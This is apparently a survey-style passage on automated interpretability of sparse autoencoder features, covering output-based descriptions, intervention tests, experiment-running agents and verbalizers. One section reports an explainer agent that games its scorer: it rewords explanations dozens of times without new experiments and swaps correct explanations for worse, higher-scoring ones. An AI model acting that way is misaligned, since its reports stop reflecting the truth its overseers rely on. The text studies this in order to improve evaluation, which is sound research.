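An explanation can predict a feature's activations perfectly without showing how the feature affects the output. An SAE has separate weights for turning a feature on (the encoder) and for what the feature adds (the decoder direction). *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly in sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it pushes the model's output towards war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". An explainer that saw only the activating passages might write "business competition", which could score well on detection but would mislead anyone who amplified the feature to get text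 about business.

### Describing a feature by the tokens it promotes

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to describe the output side. The first, vocabulary projection, treats the decoder direction as if it were the model's final activation vector and calculates which tokens it would favour:

$$\mathbf{w} = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(\mathbf{v}_f)$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_f$ is the decoder direction, LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each entry of $\mathbf{w}$ is a logit, the score the model converts into a token's probability. Suppose the rescaled direction is (1, −1), and the rows for "war", "battle" and "picnic" are (2, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The logits are then 3, 2 and −2, so the feature promotes "war" and "battle" and suppresses "picnic". An explainer reads the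 tokens with the 50 highest and 50 lowest logits and describes what they have in common.

The projection skips every layer between the feature and the output, and it works less well for features in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs the model on 32 random passages, runs it again with the feature held at a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer then describes the tokens whose logits changed most.

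Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions in two ways. In the input test, a form of generation-based scoring, a description passes if five sentences that a language model writes to fit it activate the feature more, on average, than five unrelated sentences. For the output test, the model under study continues three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature held at each of four values. A judge model sees these texts alongside two sets produced by changing other features, and the description passes if the judge picks the right set as the best fit. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with margins of error of two to three points.

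| Evidence for the description | Llama 3.1 8B, MLP features: input, output | GPT-2 small, residual stream features: input, output |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56, 50 | 44, 44 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20, 48 | 24, 43 |
| TokenChange | 25, 53 | 25, 43 |
| All three, given to one explainer | 63, 52 | 60, 47 |
| All three descriptions, joined together | 39, 56 | 42, 47 |

Combining the evidence clearly helped on the input test, but on the output test the best combination gained only two or three points over the best single method. For Gemma 2 2B, the gains were larger, at 6 to 10 points on both tests. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer descriptions may do better on the input test because they give the writer more chances to include an activating word, so some of the gain on that test may come from length.

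They also compared descriptions from activating passages with descriptions from vocabulary projection for 100 features where both descriptions had passed the tests. The two were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the projection description was a more general version of the same idea. For another 23%, the two described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

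Either output method described all the MLP features in Gemma 2 2B with over 100 times less computation than a search through 25,000 passages. The output methods also work for features that never fired in the corpus. Prompts built from the tokens these features promote and suppress activated 62% of a sample of residual stream features and 9% of a sample of MLP features. Most of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one other token, so the features may still never fire in ordinary text. Neither method suits features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks position in a passage.

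### Intervention scoring

Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation raises the probability of a text. Paulo and colleagues turn this around for their intervention score, which measures how much a text raises the probability of an explanation *z*:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature changed}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

If the scorer gives the explanation "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the ordinary text and 0.02 after the changed text, that pair contributes log 20, or about 3.

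The method starts with 40 passages that activate the feature and cuts each one off at the first token where the feature fires. The explainer receives ten of them, along with the tokens whose probabilities rose most when the researchers amplified the feature, and summarizes what the feature promotes. For the other 30, the model writes up to eight new tokens with and without the amplification, and the scorer compares the results.

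Pushing a feature hard enough could make the model repeat one word regardless of the prompt, which would be easy to explain but not very informative. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at equal strength. They define strength as the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push, which is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. They then search for how hard to push each feature to reach a chosen strength.

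The method helps explain features whose effects are simpler than the contexts that activate them. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple description, and its input-based explanation had a detection score of only 0.6. Across features in the same layer, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with lower fuzzing scores were, on average, slightly easier to explain by their effects.

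The score also separated real features from random directions, and correct explanations from shuffled ones, but it was low throughout the early layers. A low score there is weak evidence that a feature does nothing, because its effect may pass through many later steps before reaching the output.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A unit that affects the output may not carry the information its explanation names. Besides checking when GPT-2 XL neurons fire, Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons carry the information named in GPT-4's explanations. Suppose an explanation says that a neuron represents years. They run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replace the neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted answer.

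They also tested groups of neurons whose explanations mentioned the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. The tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. For each task, they swapped growing shares of the neurons, choosing them by their GPT-4 explanations, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant tokens. Choosing by explanation worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it did better but still far worse than choosing by activation.

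Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. That alone is weak evidence against the explanations, since a correctly described neuron may contribute only a little to a calculation. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, because better neurons were available and using the explanations to select neurons missed them. Even selecting by activation took hundreds of neurons, so part of the problem may be the choice of neurons as the unit to explain. The study didn't test SAE features.

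### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe features from the weights alone, without a corpus or an explainer. As in vocabulary projection, they multiply the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to find the tokens that a feature promotes. They also multiply the encoder weights by the model's token embeddings to find the tokens that turn the feature on. Two further calculations estimate how the feature changes the attention "queries" and "keys" in the next layer. Attention heads move information between tokens, and each head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones to determine where to take information from.

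Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens are similar in spelling and in meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes, in Gemma 2 9B, has top tokens such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". About a quarter of Gemma 2 features pass, but this share depends on thresholds set at the median of one chosen layer, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promote a coherent set of tokens, but more than half of those in the last layer do. Features that respond to a coherent set of tokens are common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

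The projections were tested by removing features from the model's activations at points where the features were strongly active. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the logit of its top token more than removing a matched non-semantic one. Features flagged for their role in attention also had larger effects on attention than matched features did, by a median ratio of at least 9 in every test. A feature that mainly directs attention may have no coherent list of promoted words, so a poor text explanation doesn't show that the feature is useless. The method outputs token lists and numbers, which someone still has to interpret.

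### Activation patterns as a guide to interventions

Researchers often choose to change the features whose activations best predict a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that how well a feature predicts a behaviour does not, in general, determine what changing the feature will do. Suppose two numbers in an activation vector are always equal in ordinary text, and the output depends only on the second. The first number then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the output. An explanation written from passages that activate a feature has the same limitation, because it also relies on what occurs together in ordinary text.

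In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that the discovery score ranks first barely changes this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403, although the edit to the activations is only a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

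They recommend estimating the effect of the intervention itself:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\big]$$

*H* is the model's activations at the chosen layer, *F* is the output of interest, and Δ is the planned change. The gradient ∇*F* gives the rate at which the output responds to a small change in each activation, and one backward pass computes it for a prompt. When removing a feature had any effect, this estimate predicted the direction correctly in 91–97% of cases across four models. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the feature's activation, was correct in 17–35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which uses only the last token. If a feature doesn't fire on that token, the probe predicts no change, and Guo and colleagues count this as a wrong answer.

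The gradient also ranked the most responsive feature first in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with 3 for the discovery score. It is reliable only for modest changes, and for most features it was no longer reliable at five times their maximum activation. Researchers therefore have to run stronger interventions to learn their effects.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features which closely track input tokens rarely promote those tokens in the output. They give each feature an output score by amplifying it on the neutral opening "In my experience," and checking whether its top projected tokens become likely. Dropping features with low output scores raised results on a steering benchmark from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.07. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via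 Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best for steering.

### Interventions that create unnatural states

The main objection to these tests is that they may put the model into a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point to experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. But combining natural values can also cause the problem. Suppose natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The objection therefore also applies to the swaps by Huang and colleagues, even though every value came from a real input.

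An unnatural state can be harmless. If the change **v** to the activation **h** satisfies W**v** = 0, where W is the next weight matrix, then W(**h** + **v**) = W**h** and that layer's output stays the same. The change is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary text never activates. The model may then give the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use, which would seem to confirm a wrong explanation.

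One reply is to keep changes small. When Arad and colleagues steered with a feature that fires on "primary", they saw no effect at low and medium strengths, but at high strength the model repeatedly wrote "school". Someone who tried only the high strength might conclude that the feature promotes talk of schools. Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited the KL divergence to 0.5 because higher values produced more degenerate text. This limits how much the output changes, but it can't guarantee that the internal state is natural. Using the same multiplier for all features would be no safer, since the strength needed for a given effect varies between features. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, can partly predict the strength needed from how close a feature's decoder direction is to those of other features.

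Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that keeps changed activations close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it reduced the divergence between the two without lowering the accuracy of the intervention. The penalty helps methods that learn which directions to change, but the decoder directions of a trained SAE are already fixed.

The most direct evidence comes from *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, in which Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so Liu and Chen knew which successful interventions depended on them. Two common measures of how far the changed activation lay from natural ones were little help in identifying these interventions, with AUCs from 0.20 to 0.62, often below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

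A test further downstream worked better. It restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The AUC was at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of values was unnatural.

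In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This suggests that the harmful case is uncommon for ordinary swaps and shifts, at least on simple tasks such as verb agreement and choosing pronouns. The result is weaker evidence about amplified SAE features, which Liu and Chen did not test. Their check would also miss nearly all pathways that rely on unnatural combinations.

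How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. An amplification test gives direct evidence about whether amplifying a feature makes the model write about war, whatever pathway the model uses. To test whether the model uses the feature this way in ordinary text, it would be better to remove the feature where it is naturally active and check whether war-related words become less likely.

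## Agents that run experiments to refine an explanation

An explainer that works from a single prompt cannot check its guess. An agent is a language model that can call tools and act on the results. Its main tool here runs a text through the network and returns the unit's activation. The agent can propose several explanations, write texts for which they predict different activations, measure the actual activations, and revise or drop the explanations that predicted wrongly. Templeton and colleagues did much the same by hand to work out what their code-error feature responds to.

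### Three rounds with an invented feature

Suppose a feature's top-activating examples are "Simmer for ten minutes", "Bake for 20 minutes" and "Chill the dough for two hours". An explainer would probably write "cooking times". An agent might start with that and two alternatives:

- A: cooking times
- B: lengths of time
- C: the word "for" before a number

The agent needs to test sentences for which the three explanations make different predictions. Another sentence about simmering wouldn't help, because all three predict that the feature will fire.

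| Round | Test sentence | Explanations that predict firing | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charge the battery for two hours | B, C | 8.2 |
| 1 | The film lasted 90 minutes | B | 0 |
| 2 | She paid for two coffees | C | 0 |
| 2 | Wait 30 seconds, then press reset | none (B is already out) | 7.9 |
| 3 | They waited 30 seconds | none | 0 |
| 3 | Leave the paint to dry overnight | D | 6.1 |

The battery sentence rules out "cooking times", even though that explanation fits every top example. The film sentence rules out B. C fails both tests in the second round, and the agent proposes a new explanation, D, which is "how long to do something, in instructions". D makes two correct predictions in the third round, one about a sentence with no number in it.

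### FIND and MAIA

Such an agent is hard to judge on real units because nobody knows their true descriptions. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND*, a benchmark of functions that come with correct descriptions. Some functions take numbers, some take strings, and some imitate a neuron that responds to a concept. The agent can't see inside a function, so it chooses inputs, looks at the outputs and then describes the function in words or code. Agents did better than earlier methods but still failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately. They tended to get the overall behaviour right but miss local exceptions, such as a short interval on which a numeric function behaves differently.

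*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), by many of the same researchers, introduced MAIA, a vision-language model that writes small programs to run its experiments. Its tools can find the images that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a text prompt and edit existing ones. If a neuron's top images all show dogs on grass, for instance, MAIA can generate an image of a dog on a beach to test whether the grass matters. MAIA described neurons from three vision models, and synthetic neurons with known descriptions, about as well as human experts did. The team also used it to make a classifier less sensitive to spurious cues and to find images that a classifier was likely to get wrong.

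### How the loops work for language models

Researchers build these agents in the hope that some features seem impossible to explain only because explainers get one attempt. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* states this hypothesis directly. The systems differ mainly in where their test sentences come from and what determines whether an explanation is kept.

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for better counterexamples by choosing sentences that don't activate a feature but resemble those that do. These close negatives make an overly broad explanation much easier to catch. They also write each explanation as separate components, so that it can describe a polysemantic feature, and refine it over several steps with a tree-based search. Both changes improved the explanations. Testing with close negatives also exposed biases in existing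 methods, whose explanations are often too broad.

In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the agent writes its own test sentences. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten top-activating examples and proposes several explanations, including at least one about what should not activate the feature. For each explanation, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature, and the system measures the feature's activation. GPT-5 then accepts the explanation, rejects it, refines it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. Before the final answer, a review step checks that each explanation has been tested at least two or three times and can trigger more tests. If several explanations survive, the final description includes them all.

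Experiments can show that a description is too broad or too narrow. Neuronpedia's label for one Qwen3-4B feature was "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". SAGE can also add detail that few readers would find helpful. It described another feature as an "m-final subword detector" and included a ranking of five vowel and letter-case combinations.

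*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) puts more weight on scores. For each explanation, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It ranks the competing explanations on seven measures, including versions of detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and averages the ranks. It then revises an explanation based on the measures where that explanation did worst. If two explanations with different meanings do about equally well, the agent reports the feature as polysemantic.

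### Finding features to explain

All of these loops need a feature to start from, but a researcher may only have a topic, such as Spanish. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system has a second loop for this case. The user supplies prompts in labelled groups, and the system records every feature's activation on every prompt. It clusters prompts with similar activations, then tests whether each feature's activations rank higher in one labelled group than in the others. With thousands of features, some will pass the test by chance, so the system corrects for the number of tests and requires a minimum difference between the labelled groups.

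Even then, most candidates are irrelevant. For Arabic and Hebrew together, the statistics returned 3,394 features, and a language model that screened them for relevance kept six. For the Germanic languages, it kept 30 of 753. The agent interpreted one feature in the first layer as a cue for Spanish or Hispanic language and culture, and the feature had the expected effect on the output. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified it, Gemma 2 2B completed "Hello, my name is" as Carlos, who was going to study in Costa Rica. Without the amplification, the model completed it as Michael from Iowa.

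The best check on the search used a model whose neurons other researchers had already studied by hand. Their analysis took about a day and identified four neurons involved in closing quotation marks in Python code. The automated search found two of the four in under two minutes. The user's prompts made this easier, because the 16 prompt groups included one for single-quoted strings and one for double-quoted strings. One of the two neurons the search missed fires on both kinds of quote, so a search for differences between the groups was very unlikely to find it.

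### How large the gains are

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-prompt method on 120 features, ten from each of four layers in three models, with GPT-5 writing the explanations in both cases. They used two tests. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the explanation, that activate the feature at more than half of its highest activation in the original examples. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on passages that the explainer had not seen. Averaged over the 12 layers, the results are:

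| | Neuronpedia | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE nearly doubles generative accuracy, but its loop already selects explanations by this test, writing sentences from an explanation and keeping the explanation if they activate the feature. The gain on fresh corpus passages is a better guide to whether the explanation improved, and it is only 0.07. These passages came from high, medium and low levels of activation, so they cover more than the top examples. There was no gain in one layer of Qwen3-4B, but with ten features per layer, results for single layers are weak evidence.

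Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a refined explanation ranked above the original for 79% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the explainer, 83% of 60 with Claude Sonnet 4, and 64% of 1,600 with GPT-4o mini. The original had to compete with up to four refined versions. If all five were equally good and ranked at random, a refined version would come first 80% of the time. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what chance would produce. GPT-4o mini's result was below that, because its original explanation came first more often than any one of its refined versions.

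A fairer baseline would be the best of five explanations, each generated independently from a single prompt. Choi and colleagues had already shown that generating many candidates and keeping the best works well without an agent.

One case suggests that the loop finds real errors but that its scores are very noisy. The original explanation of a Gemma feature described expressions of knowledge in discussions of technology. It missed the feature's response to informal French, which all four revisions included. Two of the revisions are nearly identical, and both describe informal French syntax and phrases, mainly in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. Yet one measure, a difference in average activation much like SASC's, was 2.53 for one of them and −0.72 for the other. The negative score means that the controls activated the feature more than the prompts meant to activate it. The difference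 in scores probably comes from the invented prompts, since the wording hardly changed.

### What the loops cost

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the extra cost on 26 features with GPT-4o mini:

| | One prompt | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 13 |
| Tokens | 727 | 16,867 |
| Time | 7 seconds | 176 seconds |
| Cost | $0.0002 | $0.0061 |

The agent costs about 34 times as much. The difference is negligible for a few hundred features, but explaining a million would cost about $6,000 instead of $200. With GPT-5.4, the estimated cost is 12 cents per feature, or $124,000 per million.

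SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn with ten starting explanations. Han and colleagues don't give a total per feature, and they report both four and ten as their usual number of starting explanations. Increasing that number from five to fifteen improved predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first few explanations.

### Agents that learn to please the scorer

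The strongest evidence against agents comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tried to build a better explainer, but it did no better than a single prompt. They began with 50 explanations that delphi, EleutherAI's software, had produced for features of Gemma 2 2B. By their standards, 19 of these failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described the input when the feature was about the output, two were wrong and three were hard to read.

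They gave their agent a tool for each kind of failure. It could sample passages from different levels of activation, write sentences designed to break its current explanation, see which tokens a feature promotes, and amplify the feature to watch the effect. It could also score its explanation and try again. Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the explaining and scoring. These are the average scores on 27 features, in percent:

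| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one prompt | 85.1 | 78.8 | 87.5 | 83.8 |
| Agent | 80.9 | 76.5 | 87.5 | 81.6 |
| Human experts | 58.0 | 58.9 | 85.9 | 67.6 |

The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. In one logged run, it tested four theories about a feature over five rounds, then tried 45 rewordings of the explanation, without running another experiment, for a gain of 2%. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because the results didn't raise detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it reached a correct explanation and then replaced it with a worse one. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its explanations came to resemble delphi's, which scored higher.

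The scores of the human explanations suggest that the scorer was part of the problem. An expert explained that one feature fires on "so far", "thus far" and "to date". That explanation scored 59% on detection, while delphi's "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%. The expert's explanation covers every passage that delphi's covers, so either Haiku applied it badly or the passages where the feature didn't fire included many uses of the other two phrases. For another feature, the expert's explanation that it anticipates words related to applications scored 55%, while delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

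Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the SAE sets a ceiling on explanation scores, since some features may have no short, accurate description. The best score by any method averaged 92% for features with at least half their activation on a single token and 77% for those with less than a tenth on any token, but each group had only five features. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both delphi and the agent, so the agent had not reached the ceiling, if there is one. Some of the script's advantage may be luck, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours explanations that happened to score well.

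Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent has the same problem because the seven measures that guide its revisions are also used to judge whether they succeeded. Their version of fuzzing also rewards vague explanations. It marks random tokens in activating passages, asks whether those tokens are responsible for the activation, and counts every yes as a success, although random tokens usually aren't responsible. An explanation vague enough to fit any token would get a perfect score. The obvious remedy is to reserve a set of passages for the final comparison and never let the agent query them.

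### Invented prompts and ordinary text

Agents mostly test features on sentences they write themselves, which tend to be short and tidy. SAGE's review step, for example, calls for simple sentences of three to ten words, but a feature may depend on context from several paragraphs earlier. If an invented sentence fails to activate the feature, the explanation may still be right about ordinary text. The feature itself may also be at fault, as in Tian and colleagues' sensitivity tests.

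When an invented sentence does activate the feature against the prediction, the result is less ambiguous, because the explanation is wrong about at least that sentence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses such counterexamples to test "reasoning" features, which researchers had identified by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on other text. Step-by-step solutions are full of phrases such as "therefore" and "let us", and a feature could respond to those alone. The study had a language model write text that activates the features without containing any reasoning, and rewrite real reasoning so that the features stay inactive. Amplifying the features also made little difference on the benchmarks. According to the study, SAEs might favour such phrases because they are few and stable, which makes them easier to capture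 with a sparse feature than reasoning, which can take many forms.

Even an odd counterexample matters to the claim that a feature represents reasoning in general. But a claim about what usually activates a feature depends on how often such text occurs, which can't be measured with invented sentences.

An agent's experiments also can't reveal a pattern the agent hasn't thought of. For example, a hypothetical feature for lengths of time in instructions might also fire on prison terms, as in "sentenced to ten years". An agent testing instructions has no reason to write about a courtroom, so its explanation could survive any number of rounds. A random sample of ordinary passages that activate the feature would probably include a few prison terms, if they are common enough. The sample should also include weak activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that more than 98% of a feature's activations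 lie below the top range, and that these weaker activations follow a much noisier pattern than the top examples suggest.

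## Models trained to read activations and describe them

The explainers described so far work from text, such as the passages that activate a unit or the tokens it promotes. A verbalizer instead receives a vector, either a whole activation or a feature's decoder direction, and describes it in words. Once trained, it can do this without searching a corpus. It can also describe a single activation from one conversation, for which there are no top-activating examples.

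### Putting a vector where a word would go

A language model computes with token embeddings rather than words, so a researcher can write a prompt such as "The meaning of X is" and replace the embedding of X with an activation from another run. The model then continues the prompt as if that activation were the embedding of X.

This can work because the residual stream is a running sum that starts with the embedding, so activations from later layers are part of the same sum. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also tried vectors from other parts of the model, but its explainers described them poorly.

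Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, insert activations into the prompts of language models that have not been trained to interpret them. The results depend heavily on the length of the inserted vector. When Li and colleagues applied SelfIE to SAE features, they tried five lengths for each vector and kept the best explanation, but the explanations still matched existing labels only about half as well as those of a trained model. Frequent errors are not surprising, because these models were never trained with later-layer activations as input.

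### Training on questions with known answers

LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Training requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find. To create them, LatentQA gives a chatbot an instruction, such as to talk about quantum mechanics, and records its activations during the conversation that follows. The answers to questions about what the chatbot is doing come from the instruction.

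Activation oracles, introduced in 2025, add other training tasks, such as classifying the original text or reconstructing the words before the activation. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned by training small additions to its weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, each of which receives the activation of one token from the original text. The paper distinguishes what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

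Oracles can perform tasks they were not trained on. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, a newly trained oracle identified languages, news topics and grammatical number with 84–93% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the question can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated story about a memorable brand name. They had trained the oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made these problems worse.

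Oracles also give no measure of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways to estimate confidence, using models fine-tuned to keep a secret word. When the possible answers were known in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Otherwise, the best estimate came from how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

### Models that describe their own features

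Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a model describes its own features better than other models do, an advantage they call privileged access. They inserted the decoder directions of single SAE features from Llama 3.1 8B into several models and trained each model to output the features' Neuronpedia labels. Another language model had written these labels from passages that activate the features.

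The explainers were tested on 1,550 features left out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each explanation matched the Neuronpedia label, and a trained scorer gave simulation scores. The last column gives simulation scores for whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. All scores are out of 100.

| Explainer | Match with label | Simulation, features | Simulation, whole activations |
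|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned first | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five lengths | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
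| Neuronpedia label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Llama 3.1 8B clearly beat Qwen, but Llama 3.1 8B's close relatives did about as well. The 70B model needed a linear map to convert the vectors into its own activation space. When Li and colleagues first trained that map to align the two models' activations, the 70B model did nearly as well as the 8B model on features. These results suggest that an explainer mainly needs activations similar to those of the model it describes. A model's own activations are the most similar available, so special self-knowledge isn't needed to explain the results.

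The similarity also reduces the training data needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its final score for matching labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

In two further tasks, models predicted the results of experiments on Qwen3 8B. In one, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations on "Paris is the capital of" with those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer predicted how the output would change. A trained copy of Qwen got 64% of predictions exactly right, compared with 54% for Llama and 5% for untrained Qwen. In the other, the explainer predicted whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change Qwen's answer, and to what. The trained copy of Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%. A copy of Qwen could do well on the hint task by working out its own answer to the question, so the first task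 is better evidence that a model can learn to describe its internal workings.

### SAEVerbalizer

*SAEVerbalizer* also trains on Neuronpedia labels, but it adds the decoder direction partway through the model instead of replacing an embedding. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the direction **v** is added to the activations $\mathbf{h}_s$ of its last four tokens at one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}'_s = \mathbf{h}_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

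Here $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the four activations, and α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the shift. If the four lengths are 90, 110, 95 and 105, their average is 100, so each activation shifts by 20 in the feature's direction. Results were similar for strengths from 0.1 to 1 but much worse at 0.01. Training updates only the layers after the insertion point, so the direction keeps its original meaning there.

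The training pairs needed heavy filtering. The researchers inspected 200 random features of an SAE for Gemma 3 27B. The top examples of 155 features had no coherent pattern, and only 23 of the other 45 features had an accurate label. The researchers therefore had Qwen3-30B check each label against up to 12 passages and kept the pairs it rated highly.

The main measure is the share of new features for which the verbalizer's explanation agrees with the Neuronpedia label. With 12,000 training pairs, agreement on features that passed the same filter was as follows, with layer numbers in brackets:

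| Model | Earliest layer tested | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% (7) | 18.7% (13) | 8.9% (17) | 3.9% (22) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% (9) | 29.4% (17) | 21.9% (22) | 11.2% (29) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% (16) | 39.4% (31) | 40.3% (40) | 24.5% (53) |

Larger models did better. Earlier layers did too, perhaps because more layers remain to turn the direction into words. Each combination of model and layer used a different SAE, so some of the variation may come from differences between the features. At layer 16 of the 27B model, agreement was 1.6% without training, 36.4% after training on 1,500 pairs and 52.3% after 48,000. It reached 80.5% on features with especially clear labels, drawn from the low-numbered entries in the dictionary, which the SAE's training prioritizes.

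The trained verbalizer also reached 64.4% agreement on a smaller dictionary for the same layer without further training. A linear map let it read features from the 1B and 4B models too, where it did slightly better than the 1B model's own verbalizer but worse than the 4B model's.

### The circularity of borrowed labels

A verbalizer trained on labels learns to predict what another explainer would write. The training labels in *SAEVerbalizer* come from activating texts, although the paper presents its method as a way to avoid superficial explanations based on such texts. If the original explainer often missed weak activations or wrote overly broad descriptions, the verbalizer will probably learn to do the same. Grading it against more labels from the same explainer would then count these errors as correct.

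The agreement rates are also weakened by the use of one model, Qwen3-30B, to both filter the labels and grade the explanations. Its grading instructions were lenient, allowing any explanation that was broader or narrower than the label or strongly associated with it. The test features had all passed the filter, so the rates don't show what happens with the many features that have no coherent pattern, for which the verbalizer still outputs a concept.

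Li and colleagues' results show how much label quality matters. Their trained explainer had a higher simulation score than the labels it had learned from. They also examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed about 44% of the failures to bad labels and about 27% to ordinary explainer errors. For example, one feature fired on phrases such as "rather than", but its label described technical terms about computation. The explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, and the judge scored it at zero.

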